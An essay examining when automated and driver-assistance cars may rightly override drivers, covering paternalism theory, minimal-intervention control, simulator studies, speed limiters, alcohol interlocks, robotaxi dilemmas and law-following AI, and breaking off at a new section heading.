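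Overrides that count as paternalism can be soft or hard, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he does and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. Arneson (1980) reports in *Mill versus Paternalism* that Feinberg concluded the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is.

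Dworkin also separates weak from strong paternalism. Weak paternalists interfere only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat the people's own ends. They would make someone wear a seat belt if that person really prefers safety to convenience. Strong paternalists also interfere with the ends. They would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really prefers the wind in his hair to safety.

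Overriding an immediate wish for the sake of a deeper goal is weak paternalism, if the designers have identified the goal correctly. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, asks the related question of whether a person's judgement is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook or by one wholly outside it. He counts a person's "true" or "ideal" self as part of her own outlook. Relying on this is risky for car designers, because they could easily assume that every customer's ideal self would drive more slowly.

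### Changing Lucy's case

Suppose the fog clears enough for Lucy to see the wreck, and she decides to squeeze past it on the left. The sensors measure a gap narrower than her car. She is mistaken about a fact, and trying the gap would defeat her own aim of getting home. Both weak and soft paternalists could accept the car overriding her until she knows how wide the gap is.

Now suppose the gap is just wide enough. Lucy knows how narrow it is and drives at it fast because she enjoys the risk. The wreck is empty and nobody else is near. A soft paternalist would have to let her continue, but a hard paternalist could stop her for her own sake. According to Arneson, Dworkin roughly concludes that restricting people's liberty may be right if it makes them better able to lead a rationally ordered life. Keeping Lucy alive arguably does that, but so would keeping her away from motorcycles and mountains.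 Such cases are also rare on public roads, where drivers who risk their own lives usually risk someone else's too.

Illness can justify a longer intervention. If Lucy has diabetes and low blood sugar has left her confused, she may steer badly and insist that nothing is wrong. Her choices are then substantially nonvoluntary, and a soft paternalist could accept a car that pulls over and calls for help. But many illnesses leave a person's judgement intact, and a migraine would not justify ignoring where Lucy wants to go. The car would also have to infer her confusion from signs such as erratic steering and slow reactions, which could equally mean that she is tired or has never driven this model. Feinberg's temporary intervention suits this uncertainty. The car could stop in a safe place, ask her some simple questions and return control if she answers them sensibly.

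The sensors may also be wrong, and what they detect as a wreck may be a bank of fog. The swerve then serves none of Lucy's aims, though it could still have been reasonable on the evidence. The same is true of a bystander who misreads a notice and drags someone off a safe bridge, but a software fault could repeat the mistake in thousands of cars. If Lucy can see that the road is clear and steers back, her steering is good evidence that the sensors have failed. A car that treats her resistance as one more mistake ignores that evidence. However, a driver who is only startled may steer the same way.

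### A right to the last word

In 2006, Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas introduced the term "technology paternalism" for the possibility that people will become subject to machines' autonomous actions. Writing about computers built into everyday surroundings, they proposed that people have a general "right for the last word". In a car, that right would let Lucy cancel any override.

There are good reasons to want such a right. If a bystander pulls a man back from a bridge, the man can ask why, argue, or break free. A driver has nobody to argue with, because engineers chose the car's response long before she encountered the hazard and without knowing anything about her. If every new car has the same function, she can't avoid it by buying a different one.

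However, the final say is worth little to someone who has no time to decide. Lucy's car swerves around the wreck before she understands what is happening, so she could only cancel the swerve by reflex. If she jerked the wheel back towards the wreck, the car would be responding to a movement she never considered. She could instead decide in advance, while parked at home, whether the car may swerve for her.

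A further reply is that people would agree to some overrides if they thought about their own weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist defence of this kind, in which paternalism is acceptable if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, people might accept a seat-belt law because they know they undervalue future benefits. They could accept emergency braking because they know they sometimes look away from the road. Another defence is that restricting a person's choices now can protect their ability to make choices later, which a fatal crash would end.

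Both defences could justify too much if designers applied them freely, including a ban on driving by hand. People might agree, on reflection, that they would be safer under such a ban, and it would preserve many people's ability to make later choices. But Lucy has not agreed to it, and she dislikes the idea. Kantian critics would add that ignoring an adult's decision fails to respect her as a rational agent, however much she benefits. The defences work best for overrides that end before the driver could have made a decision. During a longer override, such as a stop at the roadside, she has time to object, so Spiekermann and Pallas's proposal is much more persuasive.

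### The driver who gave no command

In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the driver did not steer or brake, so the car had no input to correct. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that he had used the automated steering for 37 minutes of the trip. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

The car served his wish to hand over the driving but not his goal of arriving safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this design flaw a "control gap". The design let the driver give up the work of driving safely without ensuring that the car would do it, so for long stretches neither reliably did. A control gap differs from a responsibility gap, where it is unclear who should answer for the result. The control gap would exist even if a court held the driver fully responsible for the whole trip.

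Stopping the car in the emergency lane would have been soft paternalism if the driver did not understand the danger. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give several reasons to doubt that he did. He may not have been properly trained to supervise a partly automated car, he may not have known how poorly people do it, and the name "autopilot" may have misled him. If so, his choice was uninformed, and even Feinberg could have accepted the stop. If he understood the danger and chose to accept it, stopping the car purely for his own sake would have been hard paternalism. The car could not detect which was true, but a stop would have given him a chance to find out anything he had misunderstood.

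A policy of stopping would sometimes stop attentive drivers on other trips. A sensor that measures force on the steering wheel can't distinguish a driver who is watching a film from one who is watching the road with his hands in his lap. The sensor would also miss a driver who rests a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes gives better evidence, though he can look at the road and still be thinking about something else.

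Tesla later changed its system so that drivers who ignored repeated warnings lost automated steering until they had parked. This restricts drivers less than a forced stop does, because it leaves them in charge of the car. But it works only if they can drive, so it would not help someone who had fainted.

### Correcting the driver as little as possible

When a driver does give a command, the car can limit its correction to what safety requires. Engineers call this minimal intervention. It is a form of shared control, in which the person and the system both contribute to the driving. The car carries out the safe command that is closest to the driver's own. In symbols, it chooses

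u* = the u in S for which (u − d)² is smallest

Here, d is the driver's command, S is the set of commands that would keep the car safe, and u* is the command the car carries out. If d is in S, u* equals d and the car does what she asks.

Suppose Lucy is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), and the wreck is 50 metres ahead with no room to go round it. To stop in time, she must slow down by at least 20²/(2 × 50) = 4 metres per second every second. The tyres allow at most 8. The safe range S therefore runs from 4 to 8. If Lucy brakes at 6, the car does not intervene. If she brakes at 1, the car raises it to 4, the nearest safe value.

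Sometimes there are two separate ranges of safe steering commands. Suppose Lucy could avoid the wreck by turning the wheels at least 3 degrees left or at least 5 degrees right. If she is steering straight ahead, the nearest safe command is 3 degrees left. If she has already turned 2 degrees right, the car goes 5 degrees right, because that is 3 degrees from her command, while 3 degrees left is 5 degrees from it. The method thus lets a driver influence the manoeuvre even when her own steering would not be enough to avoid the wreck.

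The smallest correction at each moment may not be the smallest over the whole manoeuvre, though. If S includes every command that leaves the car able to stop in time, the car can let Lucy continue at full speed until she is 25 metres from the wreck. She gets there in 1.25 seconds, and the car must then brake as hard as the tyres allow. A car designed to brake earlier can brake more gently, but it will also interfere with more drivers who were about to react on their own.

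How paternalistic the system is depends mostly on the choice of S. The car interferes rarely if the designer excludes only near-certain crashes, and constantly if the designer excludes every command with a slightly raised risk. In either case, the designer can truthfully call each correction minimal. The formula also measures how far a correction is from the driver's command, not how much she minds it. With a baby asleep in the back, Lucy might prefer a wide, smooth turn to a short burst of braking, even though the braking is closer to what she did by the formula's measure.

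Minimal intervention does little to help in a case like the Tesla crash. A driver who gives no command seems to want to carry on, and the closest safe alternative is usually to drive a little more slowly. Designers need a separate rule for when to stop the car if the driver no longer responds.

### What drivers can overrule today

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to measure the distance to an obstacle and how quickly the car is approaching it. Dividing the distance by the approach speed gives the time left before a collision. When that time becomes short, the car warns the driver, and it brakes if the driver does not respond adequately. Designers usually make the system brake late, because a driver who seems to be heading for an obstacle may be about to steer round it.

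Drivers can normally overrule automatic emergency braking. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in passenger cars in Europe and many other countries, requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking. Manufacturers may choose any deliberate action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or switching on the indicator. This is close to Feinberg's view, since the car intervenes until the driver shows that she knows what she is doing.

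Systems for unresponsive drivers work more slowly. If the driver stops steering, braking and accelerating, Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, for example, gives warnings and then jolts the brakes. If the driver still does nothing, the car switches on its hazard lights and comes to a stop. The driver can end this at any point by steering, braking or accelerating, so the system barely limits the control of anyone who is awake.

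UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems, which drive until they ask the person to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a controlled stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The driver can ordinarily take over by using the controls. However, the regulation lets the system reduce or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, a case much like Lucy's.

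### What being overridden is like

Only a few researchers have taken control away from people in a driving simulator. For *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018), Maurer, Erbach and colleagues tested 24 drivers in a Bosch simulator in Germany, and each driver experienced two overrides. In the first, a police car sped across a junction as the driver pulled out, and the driver's car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. In the second, the researchers had the driver take a photograph and write a text message while driving, so everyone missed the sign for the last turning. The car then braked hard and made the turn by itself. Half of the drivers heard beeps during the overrides, and half heard a spoken explanation.

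Afterwards, 23 of the 24 said they wanted the safety override in their own car. Reactions to the automatic turning were mixed. One person liked it because they often got lost, while another said it felt like an emergency. Both overrides served a deeper goal, since the drivers wanted to avoid a crash and reach the town. The results suggest that people do not accept an override just because it serves their wider plan, and that the stakes matter to them. The comparison is imperfect because the car turned abruptly while drivers were busy with their phones.

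The answers changed when the questions became more abstract. Only eight of the same 24 people preferred to hand control to the car in critical situations, while ten were undecided and six wanted to drive without automation. These answers can be consistent with the earlier ones, because someone can welcome a one-second rescue but be reluctant to give a car authority over every emergency. Maurer and colleagues instead take the change as a sign that drivers have unsteady opinions about automation. Fourteen people also said they would stop using such a system after it made an error.

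All but one of the drivers wanted a warning before the car took over, but a warning is often impossible in the emergencies where they most wanted help. The next best option was an explanation during the override. When the car made the turn, eight of the 12 people who heard only beeps disliked being informed that way, compared with two of the 12 who heard a voice. The voice did not persuade everybody. One driver who believed he had the police car under control told the system, "don't talk nonsense!"

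Video recordings showed that most drivers kept pressing the accelerator while the car braked to avoid the police car. Their feet were already on the pedal, so they were probably not trying to overrule the car. If the car had treated any pressure on the accelerator as a deliberate objection, it would have cancelled the braking that almost all of them said they wanted. This supports requiring a distinct action to cancel the braking, such as pushing the pedal to the floor.

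The test conditions may have favoured overrides more than real traffic would. The drivers came from Bosch and a nearby university, and nearly all rated themselves as highly comfortable with technology. In the simulation, the danger was real, the car always detected it, and nobody experienced a false alarm.

*Handing Over the Keys* (Linehan, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) reports a much less welcoming response at University College Cork. Twelve drivers each made two trips of about 12 minutes in a full-size Volkswagen Polo surrounded by screens. The car behaved normally on one trip, but on the other it took control nine times, whatever the driver was doing, and disabled the steering, pedals and clutch for five to 30 seconds. The researchers then interviewed the drivers at length about the experience and driving in general.

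Most drivers disliked losing control, and some called it scary. They accepted it more readily when they could see they had reacted too late, as when a pedestrian dashed in front of the car. They were bothered most by not knowing why the car had acted or how much danger they had been in. Several felt the car was judging them, and one was annoyed with himself for missing hazards. Some paid closer attention to the road so that the car would have no reason to step in, which is a useful side effect if it lasts.

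The procedure may have produced some of these feelings. Before the trip, the researchers told drivers that the device might not take over at all, "depending on the quality of your driving". It then took over nine times regardless of how they drove, so careful drivers had good reason to feel unfairly criticised. Nine emergencies in 12 minutes is also far more than anyone would meet on a real road. Linehan and colleagues say they deliberately exaggerated the danger to give people something concrete to discuss.

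Even so, the interviews point to a better design for drivers who are already reacting. Participants wanted the car to add to what they were doing, such as by braking harder once they had started to brake. Minimal intervention works this way, whereas the Cork simulator disconnected everything. Participants also wanted an explanation afterwards. Many were happier for other people to have the technology than to have it themselves.

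*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the car is wrong, which neither of the other two experiments did. Its 24 drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook a series of vehicles on a two-lane road, with the speed fixed at 50 kilometres an hour. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to overrule it to prevent a collision.

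The drivers tried two arrangements, four times each. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time, and each could sense the other's force. In "traded control", the automation released the wheel when the driver pushed hard enough and gradually resumed steering about a second after the driver stopped pushing. Drivers reacted faster under shared control and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist.

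George and colleagues predicted that five measures of driving, including reaction time and how hard people turned the wheel, would be related to how much control drivers felt. None of the predictions held. Drivers who reacted later even tended to report more control, possibly because a late correction is larger and therefore easier to notice. A driver's sense of control is thus a doubtful guide to whether she could have prevented a crash.

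The researchers did correctly predict that drivers would feel less understood by the car the more they and the automation pushed against each other on the wheel. The car was following a path recorded in advance, so it had no understanding of any driver. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because all the drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. If the finding holds more widely, drivers may credit a car with understanding their goals merely because it gives way easily. Lucy's car, which acted on her goal by steering against her, could leave her feeling misunderstood until she saw the wreck.

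## Overriding people to protect others and keep the law

A driver who is late for work may want to do 70 kilometres an hour on a street where the limit is 50. If her car refuses in order to protect people on the pavement, she can't complain that it has misjudged what is good for her, because it has made no judgement about that. Mill objected strongly to restricting people for their own good, but he thought that preventing harm to others could justify restricting them.

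The objection from paternalism therefore mostly no longer applies, but there is another. The law forbids speeding, but it usually leaves drivers able to break the limit and take the punishment. A car that cannot exceed the limit removes that choice. Someone who thinks speeding is wrong, and that the state is right to fine people for it, can still doubt that the state should make it impossible.

### Preventing an offence instead of punishing it

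Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, uses the term "impossibility structure" for a measure that the government requires, that applies to everybody, and that aims to stop an offence from happening at all. A device required in every car that brakes at red lights would qualify, but a camera that photographs cars passing them would not, because a driver can still go through and pay the fine. A device that a court orders for a convicted drink-driver does not qualify either, because it applies only to that person, whose conviction justifies the restriction. A device required in every new car also restricts people who have done nothing wrong, so it needs some other justification.

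The obvious justification is that fewer people get hurt. Prevention also spares the offender a criminal record and perhaps prison, and spares the public the cost of both. Prevention treats drivers alike, whereas police officers have to choose whom to stop and may do so unfairly. It can also reduce interference with the innocent. Rich cites expert testimony that sobriety checkpoints generally lead to the arrest of about one per cent of the drivers stopped, so about 99 in every 100 are delayed without being arrested.

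On the other side, Rich accepts that nobody has a right to commit crimes, but he worries partly that criminal laws are cruder than the harms they target. A city may set a speed limit of 50 because most accidents on a road involve faster cars, even though some drivers could safely drive at 60 on a clear morning. Ordinary enforcement deters a few of these drivers unnecessarily, while a speed limiter stops all of them. People may also have accepted the limit only because they expected the police to enforce it loosely.

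Preventing people from breaking a law can also hide that the law is bad. Mildred and Richard Loving overturned Virginia's ban on interracial marriage by challenging their convictions under it, which they could not have done if the state had made the offence impossible. Rich adds that punishment teaches people that an act is wrong, and people who have never been able to do it may not learn this. These arguments have some force against preventing crime in general, but less against preventing speeding, because people can contest speed limits at a council meeting, or drink-driving, because few people believe it is a right.

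Rich's deeper objection applies to only some crimes. In a newspaper article quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, he accepts perfect prevention for strict-liability offences, which a person can commit without intending to, but rejects it for most others because it threatens people's freedom of thought. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that speeding can be a strict-liability offence, because a court needs to know only how fast the car was going. A speed limiter likewise uses only the car's speed, regardless of why the driver is in a hurry.

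British law defines dangerous driving as driving that falls far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and that such a driver would find obviously dangerous. No sensor measures that standard, so a car designed to make dangerous driving impossible would have to apply somebody's estimate of it, and would inevitably also block some lawful driving.

### Limiting a car's speed

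Intelligent speed assistance works out the local limit from a digital map, a camera that reads road signs, or both, and compares it with the car's speed. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, distinguishes systems that only inform or warn the driver from "half-open" systems, which intervene, and "closed" ones, which make it impossible to exceed the limit. A closed system usually restricts engine power, so pressing the accelerator further has no effect. The driver still steers and brakes.

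Since July 2024, the European Union has required speed assistance in every new car. Manufacturers can choose a warning, a pedal that pushes back, or an automatic reduction in power. With any of these, the driver can still exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch the system off for the rest of the trip.

Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated how much this power to overrule the system matters in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (2005). They predicted how far accidents in Britain would fall if every car had each type of system:

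| Type of system | Fall in injury accidents | Fall in fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the driver | 10% | 18% |
| Limits speed, but the driver can switch it off | 10% | 19% |
| Limits speed, and the driver cannot switch it off | 20% | 37% |

An optional limiter is barely more effective than advice, presumably because the drivers who most want to speed turn it off. The figures are predictions based on expected changes in speed, not counts of accidents avoided, and other estimates of the advantage of compulsory systems vary widely. But *Speed and speed management*, from the Dutch institute SWOV, also concludes that systems that prevent speeding are more effective than those that advise against it.

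*Is intelligent speed adaptation ready for deployment?* (2012) reviewed 30 years of research on the technology and extensive trials on real roads, in which speeding fell significantly and users were generally positive. It nevertheless described large-scale deployment as by no means guaranteed.

Transport for London has tried something close to the compulsory version. Carsten (2018) describes a trial on two bus routes in which the equipment stopped buses from accelerating past the speed limit and drivers could overrule it only in an emergency. He calls the results mainly positive. The organisers chose routes with poor compliance, many 20 mph streets and few places for cars to overtake a bus. These routes were well suited to reducing speeding, but they provided little evidence of how other drivers behave when they are stuck behind a limited vehicle and have room to pass. Bus drivers also differ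 from private motorists in having an employer who can tell them how to drive.

### The moral case for compulsory limiters

The moral case for a closed system in every car starts with pedestrians and cyclists, who make up about a quarter of those killed or injured on the roads. They bear the risk of other people's speeding and get none of the benefit. Defenders of limiters argue that if this risk is serious enough to justify making speeding a crime, it also justifies a device that prevents the crime. They accept that a limiter may create some new risks for drivers, but think drivers should bear these to reduce the danger to everyone else to an acceptable level.

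The new risk critics mention most often is overtaking. Suppose a driver wants to overtake a lorry travelling at 80 kilometres an hour on a road with a limit of 90, and must gain 50 metres on it to pass safely. At 90, she gains 2.8 metres a second and spends 18 seconds in the oncoming lane. At 110, she spends only six seconds there. Reed and colleagues reviewed responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales. Some respondents would let an automated car speed briefly to finish overtaking, perhaps for a maximum of five or ten seconds. Others said drivers should not start overtaking if they would have to break the limit to do it.

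That reply is right about planning, but planning no longer helps a driver who has already pulled out and sees a car coming. A few seconds of extra power would protect her and the people in the other car. The limiter could allow this without letting her speed for a whole trip, so the argument supports a short exception better than it supports letting the driver switch the system off.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword objects that people stop being active moral agents when technology removes their opportunities to do wrong. However, a driver with a speed limiter still decides how closely to follow a cyclist, whether to look at her phone and whether to slow down near a school when the limit doesn't require it. She loses one opportunity for self-restraint, and it is hard to see why strangers should risk injury so that she can keep it. Brownsword also fears a slippery slope towards a society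 that controls everything by design. But accepting a speed limiter does not commit anyone to accepting the next device, since people can ask the same questions about harm, errors and exceptions each time. Rich still thinks the fear justifies vigilance, because a public used to one successful device may examine the next less carefully.

A limiter can also get the limit wrong. A camera on a motorway might read a sign on the slip road beside it, and a car that suddenly slowed from 110 to 50 km/h would endanger whoever was behind. Designers can reduce this danger by making the car slow gradually and giving the driver an easy way to override the limiter. But drivers could also use the override to speed, so the case for a limiter they can't override depends on how accurate the maps and cameras are.

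### Repeat offenders and "Mad Max"

Some American states have begun by applying speed limiters to drivers who have already broken the law. Virginia passed legislation in 2025, effective from July 2026, that lets courts put certain reckless drivers on a speed-limiter programme instead of suspending their licences. Washington State passed a law the same year, effective from 2029, for people who want to drive again after losing their licences for offences such as excessive speeding. The District of Columbia has also adopted limiters for reckless drivers.

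None of these measures is an impossibility structure by Rich's definition, because each is imposed only after a finding about a particular driver. They are therefore easier to justify than a limiter in every car. They may even increase the driver's freedom, since the alternative is often not driving at all. However, they do not prevent a driver's first offence, and people who have never been convicted cause much of the harm from speeding.

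Tesla has moved in the opposite direction by letting drivers who use its supervised driving software choose a speed profile. In October 2025 it added a profile called "Mad Max", which makes the car drive faster and change lanes more often than the others do. A driver who selects such a profile may be asking the car to exceed the speed limit for the whole trip. If so, the car is carrying out her wish to break the law, although she remains legally responsible because the system is only Level 2.

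Drivers of ordinary cars speed too, but they have to keep deciding to do so as they hold down the accelerator. A profile keeps the car speeding without further decisions from the driver, and the company has built it for every customer. Respondents to the Law Commission would not support speeding simply because an occupant asked for it, though they were discussing more highly automated cars. Some did think a car should be able to match slightly faster traffic, so that frustrated drivers would not overtake it dangerously. The engineer Chris Gerdes rejects even this in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), saying that the law gives an automated car no basis for speeding just because humans do. Safety for other people could at least be an argument for a profile that matches the speed of nearby traffic, but not for one that goes faster because its driver is in a hurry.

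### Stopping drunk drivers

An alcohol interlock prevents a car from starting until the driver blows into a tube and the device detects little or no alcohol. Courts mostly order interlocks for people convicted of drink-driving. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies and found that, while the interlock was in the car, offenders were rearrested a median of 67 per cent less often than similar offenders without one. The difference largely disappeared after the interlock was removed.

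The second finding gives some support to Rich's point that prevention does not teach. The interlock stopped people from driving drunk but did not change what they did after it was removed. The finding is also a reason to leave the device in place, and if the aim is to protect other road users, the driver's moral education is secondary.

In *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks* (2012), Kalle Grill and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist argue that all cars should have alcohol interlocks, provided the devices become cheap and convenient enough. Part of their case is that the alternatives are flawed. Enough policing to catch most drunk drivers would be expensive and intrusive, and punishments severe enough to deter them would be disproportionate, because most drunk trips end without an accident. Interlocks avoid both problems. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist reject the objection that interlocks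 take responsibility away from drivers. They give slightly more weight to the objection that interlocks are paternalistic, but think an overall gain in people's liberty could answer it.

Much of the inconvenience comes from the tube, which everyone would have to blow into before every trip. Since 2008, the US government and carmakers have been developing sensors that would measure alcohol in the driver's breath as they exhale normally or through the skin of a finger. Rich assumes a version accurate to within 0.0003 percentage points near the American legal limit of 0.08 per cent blood alcohol. He would set it to refuse drivers at 0.0797 per cent or above, so that the sensor's normal error would not let a drunk driver through.

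This means stopping some people who are just within the law. Rich points out that it reverses the principle that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. He thinks the reversal is acceptable because losing a trip is much less serious than a criminal conviction, and because even a legal amount of alcohol makes a fatal crash more likely. Neither reason covers a completely sober person whose sensor has broken. She might miss work or a medical appointment, so he also asks for strict reliability standards, annual inspections and a record she could use to claim a remedy.

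Even a very reliable sensor would stop many sober people, because most drivers are sober. A 2007 survey found that 2.2 per cent of American drivers on weekend nights were over the limit. Suppose a sensor catches all of them and wrongly stops one sober driver in a thousand. Out of 100,000 weekend-night trips, it would stop 2,200 drunk drivers and about 98 sober ones, so roughly 4 per cent of the drivers it stopped would be sober. On weekday mornings, when perhaps one driver in 10,000 is drunk, it would stop ten drunk drivers and about 100 sober ones over the same number of trips.

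A higher threshold would reduce mistakes caused by imprecise measurement, though not those caused by breakdowns. In 2010, nearly 10,000 road deaths in the United States involved drivers over the limit, and more than 6,000 of those involved drivers above 0.15 per cent, almost twice the limit. A sensor set at 0.15 would therefore address most of these deaths without affecting drivers near the legal limit. It would also let through many drivers who are breaking the law, and might lead them to think they are fit to drive. Starting at 0.15 still seems a better way to introduce the technology and find its faults than starting at 0.0797.

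### The American mandate and the "kill switch"

Congress turned this research into a legal requirement in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. The Act requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to write a standard for technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits driving. The technology may measure alcohol passively, monitor how the person drives, or combine the two. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Manufacturers do not have to comply until two to three years after NHTSA issues a final rule.

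Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, has led attempts in the House to cut off its funding, but they failed in 2023 and January 2026. He and others object that a car would judge its driver, who would have no chance to appeal, and they fear that the government could eventually use the equipment to watch people or disable their cars. Supporters, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, reply that the Act requires a system inside the car and does not give the police or anyone else remote control of it.

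The supporters are right about remote control. But "kill switch" is a less misleading description of what the driver would experience, because the Act does require a car that can refuse to drive. The Act also leaves open who may see the data. Rich warned years earlier that a record of someone's drinking would interest insurers and advertisers, and that other tracking equipment could "piggyback" on the sensor. A sensor that compares each reading with the limit and keeps only a short, encrypted log for disputes would address much of the critics' concern without weakening the protection against drunk drivers.

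Monitoring how a person drives is harder to defend than measuring their blood alcohol. Blood alcohol has a legal limit, so a car that refuses to start for a driver over the limit is preventing an offence. Weaving within a lane may mean that the driver is drunk, tired, ill or avoiding potholes. A car that intervened would be enforcing a standard of fitness that no legislature has put into numbers. It would also detect the problem only once the car was moving, when stopping can be dangerous.

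### When breaking the rule is right

A rule that the law always comes before the wishes of the person in the car would settle most cases of speeding. It works less well when breaking a traffic law would serve the law's purpose. For example, if a cyclist falls in front of an automated car and the oncoming lane is empty, the car should clearly swerve across a double yellow line.

Gerdes, who worked on this problem with Ford, thinks the law supports this. American courts have held drivers to a duty of care towards other road users, which includes obeying the traffic code except when breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. In his view, the car that crosses the line has violated the code but has not broken the law. But he says that if the oncoming lane is occupied, the car must brake as hard as it can and must not swerve into a driver who has done nothing wrong, even if the cyclist is more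 likely to die. On this account, the designers do not need to compare the value of the two lives.

His exception is definite enough for a designer to build, but it covers only collisions. British law is wider in one respect. Driving on a pavement is normally an offence, but a driver has a defence if she did it to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. Most respondents to the Law Commission's consultation thought an automated car could mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. Only a small majority would let it do so to make way for an ambulance, and about a third would let it do so to keep traffic moving.

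Speeding to a hospital does not fit Gerdes's exception, because nothing is about to hit anyone. If the hospital is 10 kilometres away on roads with a limit of 50 km/h, the trip takes 12 minutes at the limit and just over eight and a half at 70. Driving at 70 saves about three and a half minutes but nearly doubles the energy of any impact, which rises with the square of the speed. The time saved would not matter for a broken arm, but it could matter a great deal for someone bleeding heavily. Since the car may be unable to tell such cases apart, it could leave the decision to a remote operator, who could speak to the hospital and permit a higher speed on stretches without pedestrians.

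Rich is more cautious about exceptions for drunk drivers. He imagines a man who is over the limit when his pregnant wife needs to get to hospital and nobody else can drive. An emergency bypass would help them, but other drunk people would use it too, and alcohol impairs their judgement of whether an emergency is real. The police could meet every car that used the bypass, but this would take time and inconvenience sober drivers with faulty sensors. The husband might also decide not to drink that week if he knew the car had no bypass. The argument applies less well to speed limiters, because a sober driver can usually judge an emergency well enough and the car can restrict how long the exception lasts.

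A designer who puts the law first has to decide whether that means the traffic code or the law as a whole. The traffic code is easy to program but sometimes requires the wrong thing. The law as a whole includes defences for emergencies, which depend on whether the danger was real and whether breaking the rule was a reasonable response. A car that applies these defences has to make the kind of judgement that putting the law first was meant to avoid.

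### A passenger who cannot get away

In San Francisco in autumn 2024, men stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. Driving away would have served both her immediate wish to leave and her deeper goal of staying safe. The car waited because its software does not drive into people, which protected the men who were harassing her.

A human driver might have edged forwards until the men moved. If they had been trying to break in, she might have had a legal defence for driving at them. The robotaxi has much less information. Its cameras may not distinguish an attacker from a protester, a drunk or someone looking for a dropped phone, and a frightened passenger may be mistaken about what a stranger intends. Under Gerdes's principle, the car also still owes a duty of care to people who are violating their own.

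But the car usually has options other than waiting or hitting someone. It could reverse, turn across a solid line or use an empty stretch of pavement at walking pace, all of which break minor rules at little risk to anyone. It should also keep its doors locked and connect the passenger to a person who can see the scene and call the police. If the law is to rank first, these minor rules should give way here for the same reason as in the cyclist's case.

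It is much harder to decide whether the car should ever push through people who block it. Anyone who knows that robotaxis always stop can trap one, so never using force makes such threats more likely. But if the car pushed through whenever the passenger asked, it would eventually injure a bystander. It seems best to leave the decision to a human operator, who should allow force only when someone is in serious danger, although the operator may take too long to answer.

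### Banning people from driving

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard (2017) take the argument from harm to others much further in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots*. They argue that once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, it should be illegal for people to drive. Nobody would allow a robot that drove as badly as a drunk person on the road, and an ordinary human driver would be like that robot compared with a much safer machine. By the same standard, they argue that it is wrong to let driverless cars drive themselves on public roads until they are safer than human drivers.

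This ban on driving by hand would protect everyone Lucy's car might hit, so her dislike of the autopilot counts for less than it would against a ban imposed for her own good. But it is difficult to establish that automated driving is safer. Waymo simulated 72 fatal crashes with its own system in place of the human driver who had set off the collision, and reported that it would have prevented them all. Reed and colleagues note that the company published this research itself. They also cite a study by Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stopped where other drivers did not expect it.

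The main objection is that Sparrow and Howard compare driverless cars with unassisted human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause ten deaths per billion kilometres and driverless cars cause two. Banning human driving then seems to prevent eight deaths. But if speed limiters, alcohol sensors and emergency braking would cut the human figure to four, the ban would prevent only two more, and people would lose the freedom to drive for a much smaller gain. These numbers are invented, and the real gap might still justify a ban. Even so, each device that makes human driving safer weakens the case for ending it, and a legislature that values people's freedom has a reason to try those devices first.

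### Machines that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in general should put the law first. They are mainly concerned with agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts can, especially for governments. Such an agent should be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to do anything illegal for them. Otherwise, someone who wanted to commit a crime would no longer need human accomplices, who might say no.

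Under the proposal, a car could not run somebody over or flee from the police on its passenger's orders. The proposal is less helpful with traffic rules, where the main objection to it is especially clear. Legislatures wrote these rules for people and expected police and courts to use discretion in enforcing them. Reed and colleagues observe that human drivers regularly commit small infringements without legal consequence, while an automated car records each one. A car that obeyed every rule to the letter would make the law stricter than it has ever been in practice, even though nobody voted for that change.

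O'Keefe and colleagues partly avoid this by asking for strict obedience to a broad set of laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law, but not necessarily to every regulation. The same distinction makes sense for cars. A designer could treat the ban on deliberately injuring people as absolute but let the car cross a painted line to avoid a fallen cyclist. Speed limits fall between the two, because speeding briefly can prevent a crash, but habitual speeding causes many.

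## Making a person stop to help a stranger

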